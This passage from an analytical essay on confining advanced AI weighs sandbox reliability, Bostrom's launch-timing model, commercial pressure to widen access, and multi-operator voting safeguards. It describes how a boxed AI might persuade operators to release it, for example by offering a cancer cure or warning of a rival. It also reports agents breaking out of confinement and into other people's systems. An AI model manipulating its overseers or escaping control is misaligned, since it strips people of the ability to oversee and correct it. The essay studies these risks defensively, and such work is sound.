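Confinement also depends on how well people build the box. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up, while the parts it had written itself failed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). If he is right, that is encouraging for confinement, because engineers can fix such failures. But they would have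 to test the box again for every new model, and they might not know when a model had become able to escape it.

### False confidence

People who trust a box may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Anthropic writes that a tight perimeter lets developers relax their oversight, and it offers one setup so that Claude can run unattended. Relaxing oversight is sensible while the perimeter holds, but it leaves nobody watching if the perimeter fails.

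A box can also make an AI harder to watch. When Anthropic put its Cowork product inside a sealed virtual machine, customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators could retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring.

The worst case is that having a box leads developers to run an AI they would otherwise have left switched off. A box that prevents 80% of disasters makes the world no safer if developers run five times as many dangerous systems because of it.

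Defenders of confinement reply that most developers have strong commercial reasons to run their models with or without a box, so a leaky box is better than none. A developer can also plan for the box to fail by keeping the monitoring it would want without one. This takes discipline, because the monitoring will seem like a waste of money for as long as the box holds.

### A rival may connect a similar system

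Confining one laboratory's AI does not restrain another's. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that their developers have very little control over how people use them, and many of the best Chinese models are open. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's warning that users can simply remove the safeguards, and that such models could end up more dangerous than a powerful model its developer withholds.

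Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. If one laboratory confines its AI perfectly, that chance falls only to 34%, and that laboratory alone bears the burden. If all five use weaker boxes that halve their individual risks, it falls to 23%. A modest rule that everyone follows can therefore reduce the overall risk more than excellent confinement at one laboratory.

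A leading laboratory can still use its head start to take precautions until a competitor catches up, which Bostrom calls burning lead. He thinks this kind of pause has fewer side effects than one a government imposes, but today's leads are only a few months long. A longer pause needs cooperation or law. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require strong isolation for the riskiest models. Because isolation makes a model more expensive to run, they suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that comply. Strict rules in one country could also push the work to less careful developers elsewhere, a danger Bostrom raises about pauses in general.

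A boxed AI could tell its operator that a rival will release a dangerous AI anyway. This would be hard to rebut because it might be true, but it is a poor reason to release the boxed AI. A rival's dangerous AI doesn't make this one safe, and releasing both adds to the risk unless this one would help contain the other.

### The argument that delay costs lives

Bostrom gives the best published version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares the decision to launch one to a heart patient's decision about risky surgery. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because the player would otherwise be fine.

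In his basic timing model, the chance of catastrophe shrinks steadily as safety work continues. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the continuous rate at which the remaining risk shrinks. His equation for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Below that point, further waiting costs more in ordinary deaths than it saves in reduced risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20%, the formula gives:

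| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

The table also supports confinement. If studying a boxed AI makes the risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best plan is to wait about two years longer and launch at less than a fifth of the risk.

The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. An *m*₀ of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The current rate is lower because, although the average person has about 40 years left, most of the deaths come late in that period. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the middle row becomes a launch at 1% risk after a wait of about 4.3 years.

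If the AI offers only a cancer cure, even less is lost by waiting. Under the operator's decision formula, another year of confinement is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 1 in 800. Early safety work on a risky AI could easily achieve that.

The deaths are still real, and they fall on particular people. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, while the people who decide may be neither old nor sick. He worries that such people could keep postponing the launch, each time for reasons that look good to them.

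### How much a narrow channel can deliver

The best reply to the delay argument is that a boxed AI can still provide cures as text. Bostrom's paper offers some support for this, since he doubts that AI systems just short of full general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly. New medicines must go through long trials before they reach many people, and cures from an AI outside the box would face the same trials.

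Suppose an AI with full access would need one year to design a cancer treatment, a confined one would need two, and trials would take six years either way. Over the next 30 years, patients would have the treatment for 23 years with full access and 22 with confinement. Confinement would preserve about 96% of the benefit, but the one-year delay would still mean about 10 million more deaths, or roughly 27,000 a day. Both figures accurately describe the same delay, and people arguing about confinement will probably quote whichever supports their side.

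Each cure that gets out of the box also reduces the harm done by keeping the AI confined. Bostrom observes that if a specialized AI produced effective anti-aging treatments without full deployment, the best date for launching superintelligence could be much later, because fewer people would die during the wait.

The channel works less well for benefits that depend on speed. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter backed by OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, warned of a "limited window" for strengthening computer systems before AI-enabled attacks became far more common. The signatories asked AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A confined AI could examine a hospital's software, brought in on a disk, and send back repairs, but it would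 be much less useful during an attack.

### How access widens without a request

A company can gradually loosen an AI's confinement because the AI is useful. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access had since become routine and had made its developers more productive. Anthropic argued that once agents can do the work of a person or a team, companies forgo more and more by not deploying them, until the case for adoption is much stronger than the case against it, provided that the company can make the products safe.

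The operator's decision formula also applies here to a company. The more the company stands to gain from giving an AI access, the less confident it has to be that the AI is safe, even if the AI has become no safer. Claude's daily work had the same effect as an offer, without Claude having to promise anything.

Anthropic was in a better position than a guard with a dying daughter, who has one night to decide and must act in secret. It could decide openly, over months, with data on how earlier models had behaved, and it could withdraw the access. But the guard knows he is breaking a rule, and colleagues who found out would try to stop him. When a company widens access, it changes the rule, and the people who might have objected benefit from the change. Competitors that have already widened access add to the pressure to do the same.

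Developers can also loosen a box to make a product more reliable, without any persuasion by the AI. In the original version of Cowork, everything ran inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. That is about as good a defense against persuasion as software can offer. But any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that directs Claude's work outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, which may well be true.

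Developers can also narrow access. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage it could do. OpenAI went much further in the same direction by moving training offline, though only after its agents had broken into other people's systems.

### Safeguards against persuasion

The simplest institutional safeguard is to require more than one person to grant access. Suppose a laboratory requires two operators to approve, and each would yield to a certain offer 5% of the time. If their decisions are independent, both yield 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But if the second operator yields half the time once the first has, both yield 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the time. The second operator then halves the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of 20. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one release would be 22% if the operators' decisions were independent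 and 92% if they were linked in this way.

Two operators who hear the same argument and trust each other's judgment are probably closer to the second case. A laboratory could have them decide separately and also show one of them only a colleague's plain summary of the request, so that only the other sees the AI's own wording.

Mickens and colleagues propose seven administrators, with five votes needed to loosen the AI's isolation and three to tighten it. They intend this to work even if the AI has manipulated some of the seven. If each administrator independently had a 5% chance of accepting an offer from the AI and voting to loosen its isolation, at least five would do so for about 6 offers in a million. But suppose one offer in 100 is so good that each administrator has an 80% chance of accepting it, and the other offers are slightly less tempting, so the average stays at 5%. The chance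 of at least five votes rises to about 0.85%, more than a thousand times as high. Adding voters does little to protect against the rare offer that appeals to nearly everyone, and a convincing cure for cancer might be such an offer.

The low threshold for tightening is valuable in itself. If each administrator has an even chance of noticing a danger, at least three of the seven will notice it 77% of the time, but at least five will notice it only 23% of the time.

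Operators also need to see few requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones were approved. When Anthropic gave the tool a sandbox to work in freely, the number of requests fell by 84%. A laboratory could also reduce requests by settling routine matters in advance, which would make any request for wider access unusual enough to get proper attention.

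Waiting periods give colleagues time to argue against a request, but a laboratory should decide in advance how long the wait lasts and what evidence would end it. Otherwise an operator can cut the wait short out of impatience or extend it indefinitely out of nervousness while patients die.

Outside testing of an offered cure removes the reason for a private deal. A hospital with no connection to the laboratory could test the formula, and its staff should not see the AI's arguments for it. The test is useful only if the laboratory is willing to let the result change its decision, a point Bostrom makes about safety tests.

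Choosing operators with no personal stake in the cure is harder to get right. It keeps someone with a dying child from controlling the box, but it also leaves the decision to people who lose nothing by refusing. Patients could instead help write the policy, well before the AI makes any offer, without having the power to open the box. The laboratory also has a stake. An operator with a healthy family may still own shares in a company that would profit from wider access, which is a good argument for giving someone outside the company a vote.

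### Who holds which position

Vinge and Yudkowsky reject confinement as a plan for superintelligence and think safety has to come from the AI's goals. Chalmers and Yampolskiy share their doubts but still see some use for confinement.

Most people who build or design boxes see them as one layer of safety among several. Armstrong, Babcock and his co-authors, and Mickens and colleagues all take this view. Anthropic does too, though it puts the box first and uses training to steer the AI within it. All of them can accept nearly everything Vinge said about a permanent prison, because they aren't relying on one.

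In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They considered voluntary commitments inadequate. A month earlier, six large technology companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

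The scientists' letter recommends air gaps "in the short term" for models capable of cyberattacks. *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proposal as isolating AI systems until they are proven safe. Those could be very different policies. Nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable AI is safe, so a rule requiring proof could keep one offline indefinitely, with all the drawbacks Bostrom describes. A short-term rule would need a weaker standard for ending the isolation, and developers eager to use their models would have a strong incentive to push for a weak one.
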